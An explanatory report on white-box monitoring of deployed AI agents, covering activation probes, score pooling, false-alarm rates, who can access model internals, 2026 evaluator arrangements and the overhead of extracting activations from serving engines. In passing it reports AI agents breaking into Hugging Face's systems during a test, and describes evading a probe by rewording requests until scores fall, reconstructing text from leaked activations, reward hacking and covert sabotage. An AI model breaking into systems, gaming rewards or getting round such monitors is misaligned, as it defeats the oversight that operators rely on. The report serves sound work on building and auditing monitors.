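# The Cost and Feasibility of White-Box Monitoring for Deployed AI Agents

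## What monitoring an agent from the inside means

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It runs a shell command, opens a file or sends an email, then uses the result to choose its next step. Agents sometimes do things their operators would not accept. An agent may follow instructions planted in a web page (a prompt injection), help a user with a cyberattack, or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Operators therefore run a monitor, a second system that checks the agent's behavior and raises an alarm when it detects a problem.

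The obvious input for a monitor is the text of the agent's trajectory, which is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results on one task. But a language model also computes an enormous quantity of numbers to produce each word, and a monitor can use those numbers instead of the text or alongside it. This is usually called white-box monitoring.

### One step of an agent

Suppose an agent has requested a web page and the tool has returned the page's text. The agent now has to produce its next tool call.

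The serving engine, the software that runs the model for many users at once, first splits the new text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. The vectors then pass through the layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. In each layer, an attention block mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. This produces a new vector of the same length for each token, which the next layer takes as input. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used activations from Llama-3.3-70B for monitoring. That model has 80 layers and each activation contains 8,192 numbers, so each token produces about 655,000 numbers. After the last layer,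 the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the engine picks one. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

During prefill, the engine processes many input tokens at once. During decode, it generates one output token per forward pass, adding each to the text before computing the next. Attention needs a key vector and a value vector from every earlier token at every layer. Recomputing these at each step would waste most of the hardware's time, so the engine stores them in the KV cache. When a tool result arrives, the engine runs prefill on only the new tokens and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

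*Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts for three collections of agent sessions. Across the three, the median step had a history of 70,000 to 131,000 tokens, about 900 to 2,200 new input tokens, and 216 to 404 output tokens. So most of the new activations in a step come from reading the tool result, and only a small share come from the agent's own writing.

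The cache is large. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

$$2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads (the parallel units of attention that keep their own keys and values), $D$ the length of each head's vectors, $S$ the number of tokens and $b$ the bytes per number. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model this comes to about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a context of 128,000 tokens. Yet the cache does not contain the activations, only the keys and values that the model derived from them. At the same precision, the activations of one token across all 80 layers would take 1.25 MiB, four times its entry in the cache. The engine has no use for an activation once later computation has consumed it, and it reuses the memory. A monitor has to copy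 the activations out as they appear, at a cost that depends on the extraction tool, or else run the same text through the model a second time.

### From activations to a score

A probe is a small classifier that someone has trained on a model's activations. The linear probe is the simplest sort and still a common one. Take the activation $x$ of one token at one chosen layer, and compute

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

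Here $w$ is a vector as long as $x$, $w \cdot x$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and $b$ is a single number, unrelated to the bytes above. To find $w$ and $b$, a researcher collects texts labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, and uses an optimiser to adjust $w$ and $b$ until harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. The vector $w$ can be thought of as a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a token lies. An operator who prefers a number between 0 and 1 can apply the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to a score $z$.

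That gives a score per token, whereas an alarm needs one score for the whole text. The step in between is pooling, and the two basic options are the mean and the maximum:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(w \cdot x_j + b), \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_{j}\,(w \cdot x_j + b)$$

How a monitor combines token scores affects which attacks it misses and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a tool result of 1,000 tokens contains a planted instruction ten tokens long, and those ten tokens each score +5 while the other 990 score −1. The mean is −0.94, barely different from the −1 of a clean page. The maximum is +5, but a clean page with one odd token scoring +5 has the same maximum and would raise a false alarm. A compromise is to average over a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a ten-token window, the planted instruction still scores +5, while the page with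 the odd token scores only −0.4.

Research groups combine token scores differently because their targets differ. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They favour maximum-like pooling because a harmful passage may fill a small part of a very long prompt, and an average would dilute it. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average over a sliding window during training so that a single spurious token doesn't cause a whole exchange to be flagged. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, and whether the stakes are high often depends on the entire text. Their probes that weigh every token did best, and those that use the plain maximum did worse.

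The alternative to these methods is the text judge, a language model prompted to rate an agent's conduct from its transcript. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. Their judge receives the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs, writes out some reasoning, and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They remove the agent's own reasoning text because it may be unfaithful or illegible, or may be missing in future models. Other judges see that reasoning, so monitors described as "text only" can differ considerably in how much text they receive.

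### Hits, false alarms and rankings

For both probes and judges, an operator has to pick a threshold score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that do.

Suppose a judge scores four harmful trajectories at 9, 7, 7 and 4, and ten harmless ones at 8, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. If the monitor flags every score of 7 or above, it catches three of the four harmful trajectories (TPR 75%) and wrongly flags one of the ten harmless ones (FPR 10%). Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only one of the four harmful trajectories.

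AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. In the example, 4 harmful and 10 harmless cases make 40 pairs. The harmful case that scores 9 is higher than all ten harmless cases, the two that score 7 are each higher than nine, and the one that scores 4 is higher than eight. That is 36 of the 40 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90, compared with 0.5 for chance.

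Despite its AUROC of 0.90, this judge misses three harmful cases out of four if the operator can tolerate no false alarms. The same thing happens with real monitors. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe that read a 7-billion-parameter agent's activations just after the agent had taken in a tool result with a planted instruction, to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and labels the result as short of support, so the zero is better read as a warning than as an estimate. Low false positive rates matter so much because misconduct is rare. If ten of 100,000 trajectories are harmful, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 1,000 false alarms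 for someone to review.

### Three things called white-box monitoring

White-box access to a model is the ability to read its activations or weights, not only its text. Auditors use a stricter definition. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) reserves "white-box" for full access, including gradients and the freedom to fine-tune, and classifies partial views of activations as grey-box. A monitor that gets one layer's activations through an interface would be grey-box under that definition, but it is white-box in the monitoring literature, where the label covers at least three practices.

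In the simplest case, someone who controls the agent's weights uses a probe to read the agent's own activations during the original run. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, found almost identical performance when they reconstructed their caches later by replaying the exact tokens through the same weights.

Other monitors use the agent's output probabilities, the numbers from which the engine picks each token. Whether these count as internal is a matter of convention. Casper and colleagues call them grey-box, and *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) defines a black-box monitor as one that does without them. They fall outside the definition above because they are neither activations nor weights, though they are not plain text either. They can still be informative. Oldfield and colleagues gave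 models a question together with a hint from the user, and trained monitors to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 across four models, against 0.96 to 0.98 for a monitor with access to the original computation. The gap was much less reliable on questions where rewording changed the model's unhinted answer. It also requires two fixed answers to compare, which an agent in the middle of a long task seldom has.

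The third practice uses an observer, a separate open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that receives the agent's transcript as input. The probe runs on the observer's activations. This is white-box monitoring with respect to the observer, because the monitor needs the observer's weights and access to its activations, but black-box with respect to the agent, because the monitor uses only the agent's transcript. If two agents produced the same transcript, one through an honest mistake and the other through deliberate sabotage, the observer's activations would be identical in both cases. No probe on those activations could tell the two agents apart, though a probe on the agents' own activations might.

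"White-box" describes a relation between a monitor and a particular model. McKenzie and colleagues implicitly use the word this way. For one of their "black-box" baselines, they replace the output layer of a second language model with a linear classifier and fine-tune the whole model. This baseline works much like an observer with a probe, but it is black-box because it has no access to the model being monitored.

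Gao notes that a frozen model computes its activations from its input by a fixed function, so if the monitor has every token the agent had, the activations contain no further information about the agent's conduct. This means the two agents in the example would have to differ in their weights or in some text that the transcript leaves out. A reader with unlimited computing power and access to the function could work out the activations from the tokens, but real text judges fall far short of this. Internal access therefore offers either a view of something missing from the transcript or the same information in a form that a small classifier can use easily.

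### Two different claims

People who recommend internal access claim that a probe is cheaper than a text judge at equal detection, and that it detects more. They often make both claims in the same paragraph.

The case for probes on cost is that the agent already computes the activations they read. Kramár and colleagues point out that running a comparably capable judge over all traffic could double the bill, whereas a probe adds only its own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their preferred probe takes roughly 16,000 operations per token and a judge with 8 billion parameters takes 16 billion, about a million times as many. Their estimate explicitly assumes that extracting the activations adds no cost, which is the assumption that most needs checking for an agent on a production serving engine. Their probes performed about as well as medium-sized judges on AUROC, but at a false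 positive rate of 1% the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best judge 55%. To support the claim about cost, a study has to show that the probe detects as much as the judge at the false positive rate the operator will use, and then compare the full cost of both, including extraction.

The claim about detection has a different motivation, which is that a model's computation may reveal what its text does not show. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which itself proposes a black-box method, acknowledges that activations could show a drift towards sycophancy when the text looks harmless, though users of closed models can't check this because they don't have the weights. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports signs of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) while the output still seemed benign or ambiguous.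 It also claims that activations can reveal the problem sooner than a judge can, because a judge has to wait for the finished response. That claim seems overstated, since Cunningham and colleagues describe a text classifier that checks a response in batches of tokens while the model is still writing it.

McKenzie and colleagues are enthusiastic about cost but leave open whether any safety-critical state is visible only from the inside. Settling that requires measuring how much detection improves when internal access is added to a good text judge, on the same data and at the same false positive rate. Beating a judge is not enough, because the judge may have been carelessly prompted. If a probe catches 50% of harmful cases and such a judge catches 40%, a better prompt might have raised the judge to 55%. A probe that catches only 30% could still be strong evidence that some states are visible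 only from the inside, provided the judge missed most of those cases and the two together raise no more false alarms than the judge alone.

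## What access to a deployed agent's internals requires

White-box monitoring requires access to the numbers a model computes internally. An operator that runs the model on its own hardware can copy out any of these numbers, but one that rents the model gets only what the provider chooses to send, which is mostly text. Many operators therefore can't get the access they need, however much engineering they are willing to do.

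### Four levels of access

A monitor that gets only text can still, for example, hold a tool call until a text judge has rated it. What it catches depends partly on whether the text includes the agent's reasoning, which many models write out before they answer or act.

Output probabilities add information about how likely the model was to produce each token. If an agent writes a command to delete a folder, and the model gave the folder's name a probability of only 0.3, the monitor could ask a person to confirm the command. A monitor can also use probabilities to compare two fixed answers, as Oldfield and colleagues did. But probabilities are a poor substitute for activations, because they come from the end of the computation, after the model has reduced its internal state to a prediction of the next token.

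A linear probe needs only a feed of activations from one layer, and if the feed is live, the probe can score a planted instruction before the agent responds to it. However, a feed lets the operator read activations but not change them. Suppose a probe for sabotage scores high on all long shell commands. To learn whether the probe's direction has anything to do with sabotage, a researcher could push the activations along that direction and see whether the agent's behavior changes, but this requires the ability to change activations. Casper and colleagues list the techniques available to an auditor at each level of access, and by their account mechanistic interpretability (tracing how a model computes its output) and fine-tuning both require more than partial access.

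Someone who has the weights can keep the text of a trajectory, replay it months later and read any layer, so they don't need to decide in advance what else to save. They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter a score. But anyone who holds the weights can copy them. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model is a file of about 140 GB. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that avoids this risk, which they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model through a controlled interface but can't copy its parameters. According to their table, this permits every technique that full access does, apart from the copying, which seems to be enough for monitoring.

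### Three kinds of operator

Some developers serve their own models. Other firms download an open-weight agent and host it themselves, and many more rent a closed agent through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's model. The table shows what each group has or lacks for running a probe on the agent's own activations.

| | Developer serving its own model | Firm hosting an open-weight agent | Firm renting a closed agent |
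|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Owns them | Downloads them | Cannot get them |
| Serving engine | Controls it, but any change affects every customer | Controls it, and has to add extraction software | The provider controls it |
| Labelled training data | Customer traffic where the terms allow, plus staged misconduct | Its own agent's trajectories, plus staged misconduct | Its own transcripts, with no activations to match |
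| Storage | Scores for all traffic, activations for a sample | The same on a smaller scale | Transcripts only |
| Staff | Serving engineers, probe researchers, people to review alarms | The same skills, often in one small team | People to review alarms and maintain a text judge |
| Permission to keep data | From its customers | From its own users and employees | From its own users, within the provider's terms |

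Developers face the fewest technical obstacles, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built probes for their own models. Getting permission to keep customers' data is harder. OpenAI, for instance, has an arrangement called Zero Data Retention for organisations, under which its API works without stored responses. A probe could still score these customers' requests as they pass through, but OpenAI would have no saved trajectories from them to train a probe on or to examine when an alarm goes off.

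A firm that hosts an open-weight agent has the weights, all of the agent's reasoning and its own users' data, but it usually lacks examples of misconduct. If one trajectory in 10,000 is harmful, collecting 500 harmful ones from real traffic would take about five million trajectories, and someone would have to find them. The firm therefore has to stage misconduct, for example by planting instructions in web pages that a test copy of the agent will visit, and hope that real misconduct produces similar activations. A text judge also needs some labelled cases to set a threshold, but the firm can start using one with only a prompt. To monitor internals, the firm also needs someone who can modify a serving engine without breaking it, and it has to accept any slowdown from extracting the activations.

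Storage needs depend on what the operator keeps. In Llama-3.3-70B, one token's activation at one layer takes 16 KiB at two bytes per number. A trajectory of 100,000 tokens produces 1.6 GB of activations at one layer and 131 GB across all 80, while its text takes perhaps 400 KB. Most operators cannot keep all the activations. They can instead keep just the probe's scores, which are about as small as the text, or keep the text and run it through the model again to train a new probe.

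A firm that rents a closed agent cannot monitor the agent's own activations. It can instead build a tool like *Nautilus Compass*, which plugs into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and compares each user prompt with a list of sentences describing good and bad working habits. On held-out prompts from real sessions, it reached an AUROC of 0.83, though a language model supplied the labels. Its drift score uses only the user's prompts, so it misses what the agent does between them. A text judge reading the full transcript would cover that work. The firm could also host an observer model to read the same transcript, but both would miss anything the transcript leaves out.

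### What closed APIs return

As of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models states that the API doesn't show customers the reasoning tokens, though it bills for them as output. The API does report how many there were, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. In some modes it also returns the reasoning in encrypted form. The customer can't read this, but their software can send it back on the next call so that the model can continue its reasoning.

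Gao's argument that activations contain nothing beyond the agent's input applies to a monitor that has every token. A firm that rents its model can't give its monitor every token, so even a perfect text judge would be missing evidence. The provider has access to more of the text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring the company's frontier models across most internal and external deployments. It gives the example of a model that writes out its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. OpenAI, unlike its customers, can look for such statements in the model's reasoning.

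Output probabilities are available for some models. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for API requests published in January, lets a customer request encrypted reasoning and log probabilities for the output text, neither of which is an activation. In July 2025 Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, listed log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. Its March 2026 API reference includes a general option to request them for chat completions, but that doesn't guarantee that every model supports it. Most capable agents are reasoning models, so a firm that wants to build a monitor on probabilities should test the exact model first.

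In May 2026, *Nautilus Compass* listed Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini as models whose hidden-state activations API customers cannot access. Anthropic's and Google's terms for reasoning text and output probabilities may differ from OpenAI's.

### Private text and stolen weights

An operator that gets activations has to protect them as carefully as the text they came from. Activations contain more information than a linear probe extracts, and someone who had both the activations and the model's weights could probably recover the text.

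An attacker could try to reconstruct a message from leaked activations one token at a time, since guessing the whole message at once would be infeasible. In a standard language model, the first token's activation depends on that token alone. The attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the model, keeps the one whose activation matches, and then repeats the process for the second token with the first one fixed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token message takes at most 100 million guesses, which is a large but not absurd amount of computation. The attack assumes that different tokens give distinguishable activations, and rounding differences between machines would complicate it. It also requires running the model, so leaked activations are more dangerous for an open-weight agent, whose weights the attacker can download, than for a closed one.

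The safest policy is to delete activations as soon as the probe has scored them. But training a better probe then means running the original text through the model again, which requires permission to have kept that text.

Weights need a different kind of protection because a provider can't recover a stolen copy or cancel it like an API key. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could run the model without the provider's monitors and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Every third party that holds a copy is one more place to steal it from. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an API key for public models and, in a later incident, probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

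Casper and colleagues suggest these protections: restricted interfaces, secure research rooms, and legal agreements borrowed from industries that already have audits. In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* made a related case for moving evaluators into the developer's offices, where they can see more under stronger security.

### What outside evaluators got in 2026

Evaluators have the strongest case of any outsiders for seeing inside a closed model, so their access is a rough upper limit on what a customer could expect. In early 2026, they mostly got better text to examine. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

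The promises grew after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who would have about the same access as an employee. Anthropic said these evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The main reason for this access, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose well before the model reached its final version, the one outsiders had usually tested.

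All of this access is voluntary. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined that same September to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more generous of the two that followed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. The evaluators don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about its architecture because evaluators may also work for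 other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

CNA's account doesn't mention activations, but two of the exclusions affect them. Activations from real traffic derive from customer data, and raw activations reveal part of the architecture, since the vector's length is the model's width and the number of layers is its depth. METR could use an internal tool that returned only probe scores without violating either exclusion, but a full feed of activations from live traffic would be hard to reconcile with them.

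OpenAI announced its program on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, offer assessors some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). That sounds like access to weights, but the tasks are mostly about behavior:

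- METR will sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and study the results, along with the records of the monitors that watched it.
- Apollo Research will spend four months on whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such behavior would be detectable.
- Transluce, another research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
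- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze model internals.

Goodfire is the only one of the four firms whose stated task is to look inside the model, and it is also the least like an independent auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire has relevant experience. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking in real time, although Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has an obvious interest in that result.

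Critics say the program falls short of the September pledge. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to internal Slack, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI could cite any of these reasons to refuse a request for activations.

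Even the access developers do grant takes up staff time. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion included barring evaluators from working at two labs at once and having lab employees watch the embedded teams as they work. A provider might supervise a handful of evaluators this way, but it could hardly do so for thousands of customers.

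### Probes run by the provider

A provider could give customers some of the benefit of white-box monitoring without giving them access to the model's internals. It would run probes on its own servers and return a score with each response. The weights and activations would stay on those servers, and the score would reveal very little about the architecture. None of the API documents or access agreements described above includes such a service, so it is best treated as a proposal.

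Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the nearest precedent, on a much smaller scale, in which the company gave government testers direct access to its safety classifiers' scores. Anthropic considers this useful because testers who can see the scores find weaknesses faster. If customers could see them too, an attacker could open an account and reword a malicious request until its score dropped, then send it. A provider could reduce the risk by returning only alarms, delaying the scores or vetting customers, but the first two would also make the service less useful to an honest customer who wants to stop an agent before it acts.

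The customer would have to trust the provider to run the probe on every request, including the hidden reasoning and any additional agents that the first one starts. The customer would also have to trust the provider to train the probe on data that resembles the customer's tasks, and to tell customers when it changes the model or the probe, because either change can alter what a score of 0.8 means. The provider has a conflict of interest, since a high score is often evidence that its own model has misbehaved.

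The customer can test some of this. If it runs 300 harmless tasks and gets no alarms, it can be about 95% confident that the false positive rate on tasks like those is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks with no alarms. The customer can also plant instructions in web pages and count how many the probe catches. It can't easily stage deliberate sabotage by the provider's model, which is the case where access to the model's internals would be most valuable.

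An embedded evaluator could check more, including whether the probe ran on all traffic. In one such audit, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

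## The overhead of extracting activations from a serving engine

An operator who controls both the weights and the serving engine still has to get activations out of a running model without slowing it down for users. When McKenzie and colleagues estimated the cost of a probe, they assumed that this step added nothing to it. Published measurements of the overhead range from under 1% to over 700%, depending on the tool and how much data it extracts. If 100 GPUs are just enough for an operator's traffic, losing 2% of their throughput means adding about two more, and losing 40% means adding about 67.

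### Why reading activations slows a model down

A forward pass is a long series of small GPU programs called kernels, which the CPU ordinarily launches one by one. During decode, a kernel has so little work that it can finish before the CPU has launched the next one, leaving the GPU idle. Serving engines avoid this with CUDA graphs, which record the whole series of launches and replay it on the GPU without the CPU launching each kernel. But as *RoCoKV* (2026) explains, nothing inside a graph can make the CPU and GPU wait for each other.

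That restriction rules out PyTorch hooks, a common research tool. A hook is a Python function that PyTorch calls each time a chosen part of the model finishes. Because Python runs on the CPU, a server with hooks has to abandon the graph and go back to launching its kernels individually, a mode called eager execution.

Copying causes a separate delay if the GPU has to wait for an activation to reach the CPU's memory before starting the next layer. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, while testing their extraction tool, DMI-Lib. PyTorch hooks, which have both problems, added 114% to the time of a prefill step and 117% to the time of a decode step. The Hugging Face library has a built-in option that returns hidden states, the name most serving software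 uses for activations. This option leaves the computation nearly intact but makes the GPU wait during copying. It added 106% to prefill, where the model produced activations for 8,192 tokens at once, but only 11% to decode.

Yu and colleagues then removed the part of DMI-Lib that keeps its work inside the graph. Its overhead rose from 1.4% to 22% in prefill and from 5% to 64% in decode, and almost all of the increase was computation time. Losing the graph therefore mostly slows decode, unlike blocking copies, which mostly slow prefill. Both would slow an agent, because it reads tool results in prefill and writes its reasoning and tool calls in decode.

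Monitoring can also reduce how many requests the server handles at once, because any GPU memory a monitor reserves comes out of the KV cache. vLLM sizes this cache at startup by running a trial forward pass and measuring how much GPU memory is left. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) shows how large the effect can get with sparse autoencoders, which expand each activation into a much longer list of features. Five of them took up 11.5 GB on each of the four GPUs serving Llama-3.1-70B. The server ran about 35 requests at a time with the autoencoders loaded, and about 50 after it returned their memory to the cache. A linear probe for the same model has 8,192 weights and takes up 16 KiB, so only the buffers around it could use enough memory to matter.

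Some intermediate results never reach the GPU's main memory, because engines combine several operations into one kernel to avoid writing them out. Extracting these results requires splitting or modifying the kernel. Attention scores, which measure how much each token draws on each earlier one, are the main example. Blum and colleagues wrote a modified attention kernel that keeps only the scores above a threshold. With 16,000-token prompts, it added 4.9% to the time between output tokens, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores.

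Breaking up a kernel can also change the model's output slightly, because the GPU rounds numbers when it writes them to memory. Yu and colleagues checked this on another small model. Reading the activations between layers left the output identical to the last bit, but reading the queries and keys inside attention changed it at 16-bit precision. An ordinary linear probe only needs the activations between layers, so it avoids both the extra kernels and the changed output.

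### How much data leaves the GPU

A GPU usually sends data to the CPU over a PCIe link. The amount a monitor sends each second is

$$r \times \ell \times d \times b$$

where $r$ is the number of tokens per second, $\ell$ the number of layers it reads, $d$ the length of an activation and $b$ the bytes per number. For a single request, the number of tokens takes the place of $r$. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, gives the example of a request with 8k tokens (8,192) and four layers of Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. That comes to 8,192 × 4 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 268 MB, which is far too much to put in the server's reply.

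Suppose a server runs a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, and processes 10,000 tokens a second, input and output combined.

| What leaves the GPU | Per token | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 13 GB | 1.1 PB |
| Activations from one layer | 16 KB | 164 MB | 14 TB |
| One 4-byte score, computed on the GPU | 4 bytes | 40 KB | 3.5 GB |

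A PCIe 4.0 link with 16 lanes can carry about 32 GB a second in each direction, so in theory it can handle even the 13 GB a second in the first row of the table. That rate would be hard to sustain in practice, because the CPU has to store all that data and the traffic comes in bursts, with prefill producing activations much faster than decode. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently (2026)* describes bulk extraction without a specialised tool. Saving the hidden states slowed generation so much that it became the project's main use of compute. The runs took weeks to months and left about 3 TB of data, which a system running at the first row's rate would produce in less than four minutes.

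Reading activations from fewer tokens also reduces the amount of data to extract. At the step sizes He et al. reported for agents, roughly 1,100 to 2,600 new tokens, one layer of the 70B model produces 18 to 43 MB per step. A probe that reads only the last token before the agent acts needs 16 KB. However, an instruction planted early in a tool result may leave little trace in the last token's activations, so the probe could miss it.

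The design with the least overhead keeps the activations on the GPU and sends out only the probe's score. Blum and colleagues built such a system, OrigaMI, on top of vLLM. The operator specifies which layer to read and what to compute in a few lines of code. A compiler then inserts the probe into the model's CUDA graph, so it runs each time the graph is replayed. The scores take up a few bytes per request, and the CPU collects them between forward passes, when the engine already has to synchronise.

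They tested nine programs, some that read activations and some that change them, on four models of up to 123 billion parameters. The mean overhead was 1.84% at full load, with prompts of 512 tokens and outputs of 128. The program with the highest overhead changed the activations at every layer, and a probe reading a single layer had among the lowest. In Gao's audit, a single-layer hook had even lower overhead, 0.067% at batch size eight.

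*vLLM-Lens*, a research plugin, also reads one layer but returns the activations of every token. It ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM on OPT-30B, an older open-weight model. The activations from one layer of a model that size need far less than the full bandwidth of a PCIe link, so the delay probably comes from how the plugin copies and handles the data. If a tool keeps the CUDA graph intact, though, its overhead depends largely on what the monitor sends off the GPU, and a probe that sends only scores should add a percent or two of overhead.

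OrigaMI is still a prototype. It doesn't isolate probes' memory from each other, and it doesn't check that an operator's custom code is safe to run inside a graph. It also can't apply different probes to requests that share a cached prefix. This matters for agents because they often start from the same long system prompt, and an operator might want an extra probe only on those with access to production servers.

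### vLLM's built-in extraction

vLLM has had a built-in way to save hidden states since version 0.18.0. Its developers added this feature for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so people who train them need hidden states in bulk. vLLM already had code to pass these states to the draft model.

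Schmitt-Ulms explains that the feature reuses this code by having the operator configure a dummy draft model that drafts no tokens. vLLM passes the hidden states from the chosen layers to this model, which writes them directly into its own KV cache. A KV connector, the component that normally moves cache entries between machines or to disk, then saves them to a file. This design lets vLLM manage the memory for hidden states as it manages the rest of the cache, and it adds no overhead to servers that don't use the feature.

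The first version saved hidden states only for the prompt and used blocking writes to save them to disk, which would have ruled it out for monitoring an agent's output as well as its input. According to vLLM's current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, a request can now ask for the output tokens too, though the default is still the prompt alone, and eight threads write the files in the background. Operators have to turn off chunked prefill because it doesn't work with the feature, according to the same documentation, even though Schmitt-Ulms had listed it among the features that the design would support.

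Chunked prefill splits a long input into pieces and processes them alongside other users' output tokens. Without it, one agent that reads a long file can delay every other user on the server. The extraction feature may also prevent the operator from using real speculative decoding, because its dummy model occupies the setting that would otherwise name a real draft model. Schmitt-Ulms puts the speedup from speculative decoding at up to two to five times, mostly on lightly loaded servers. An operator who relies on speculative decoding should first check whether it still works with extraction enabled.

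Saving activations also uses memory. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model, saving one layer's activations adds 5% to the size of the KV cache, and saving four layers' adds 20%.

The main drawback for a monitor is that the server returns the file's path together with its response, so a probe can't stop the model halfway through a sentence. This matters less for an agent than for a chatbot, because software still has to execute the agent's tool call, and the operator can hold the call until the probe has read the file. The files also need protection, because each one contains the token IDs along with the hidden states, and anyone with the model's public tokenizer can turn the IDs back into text.

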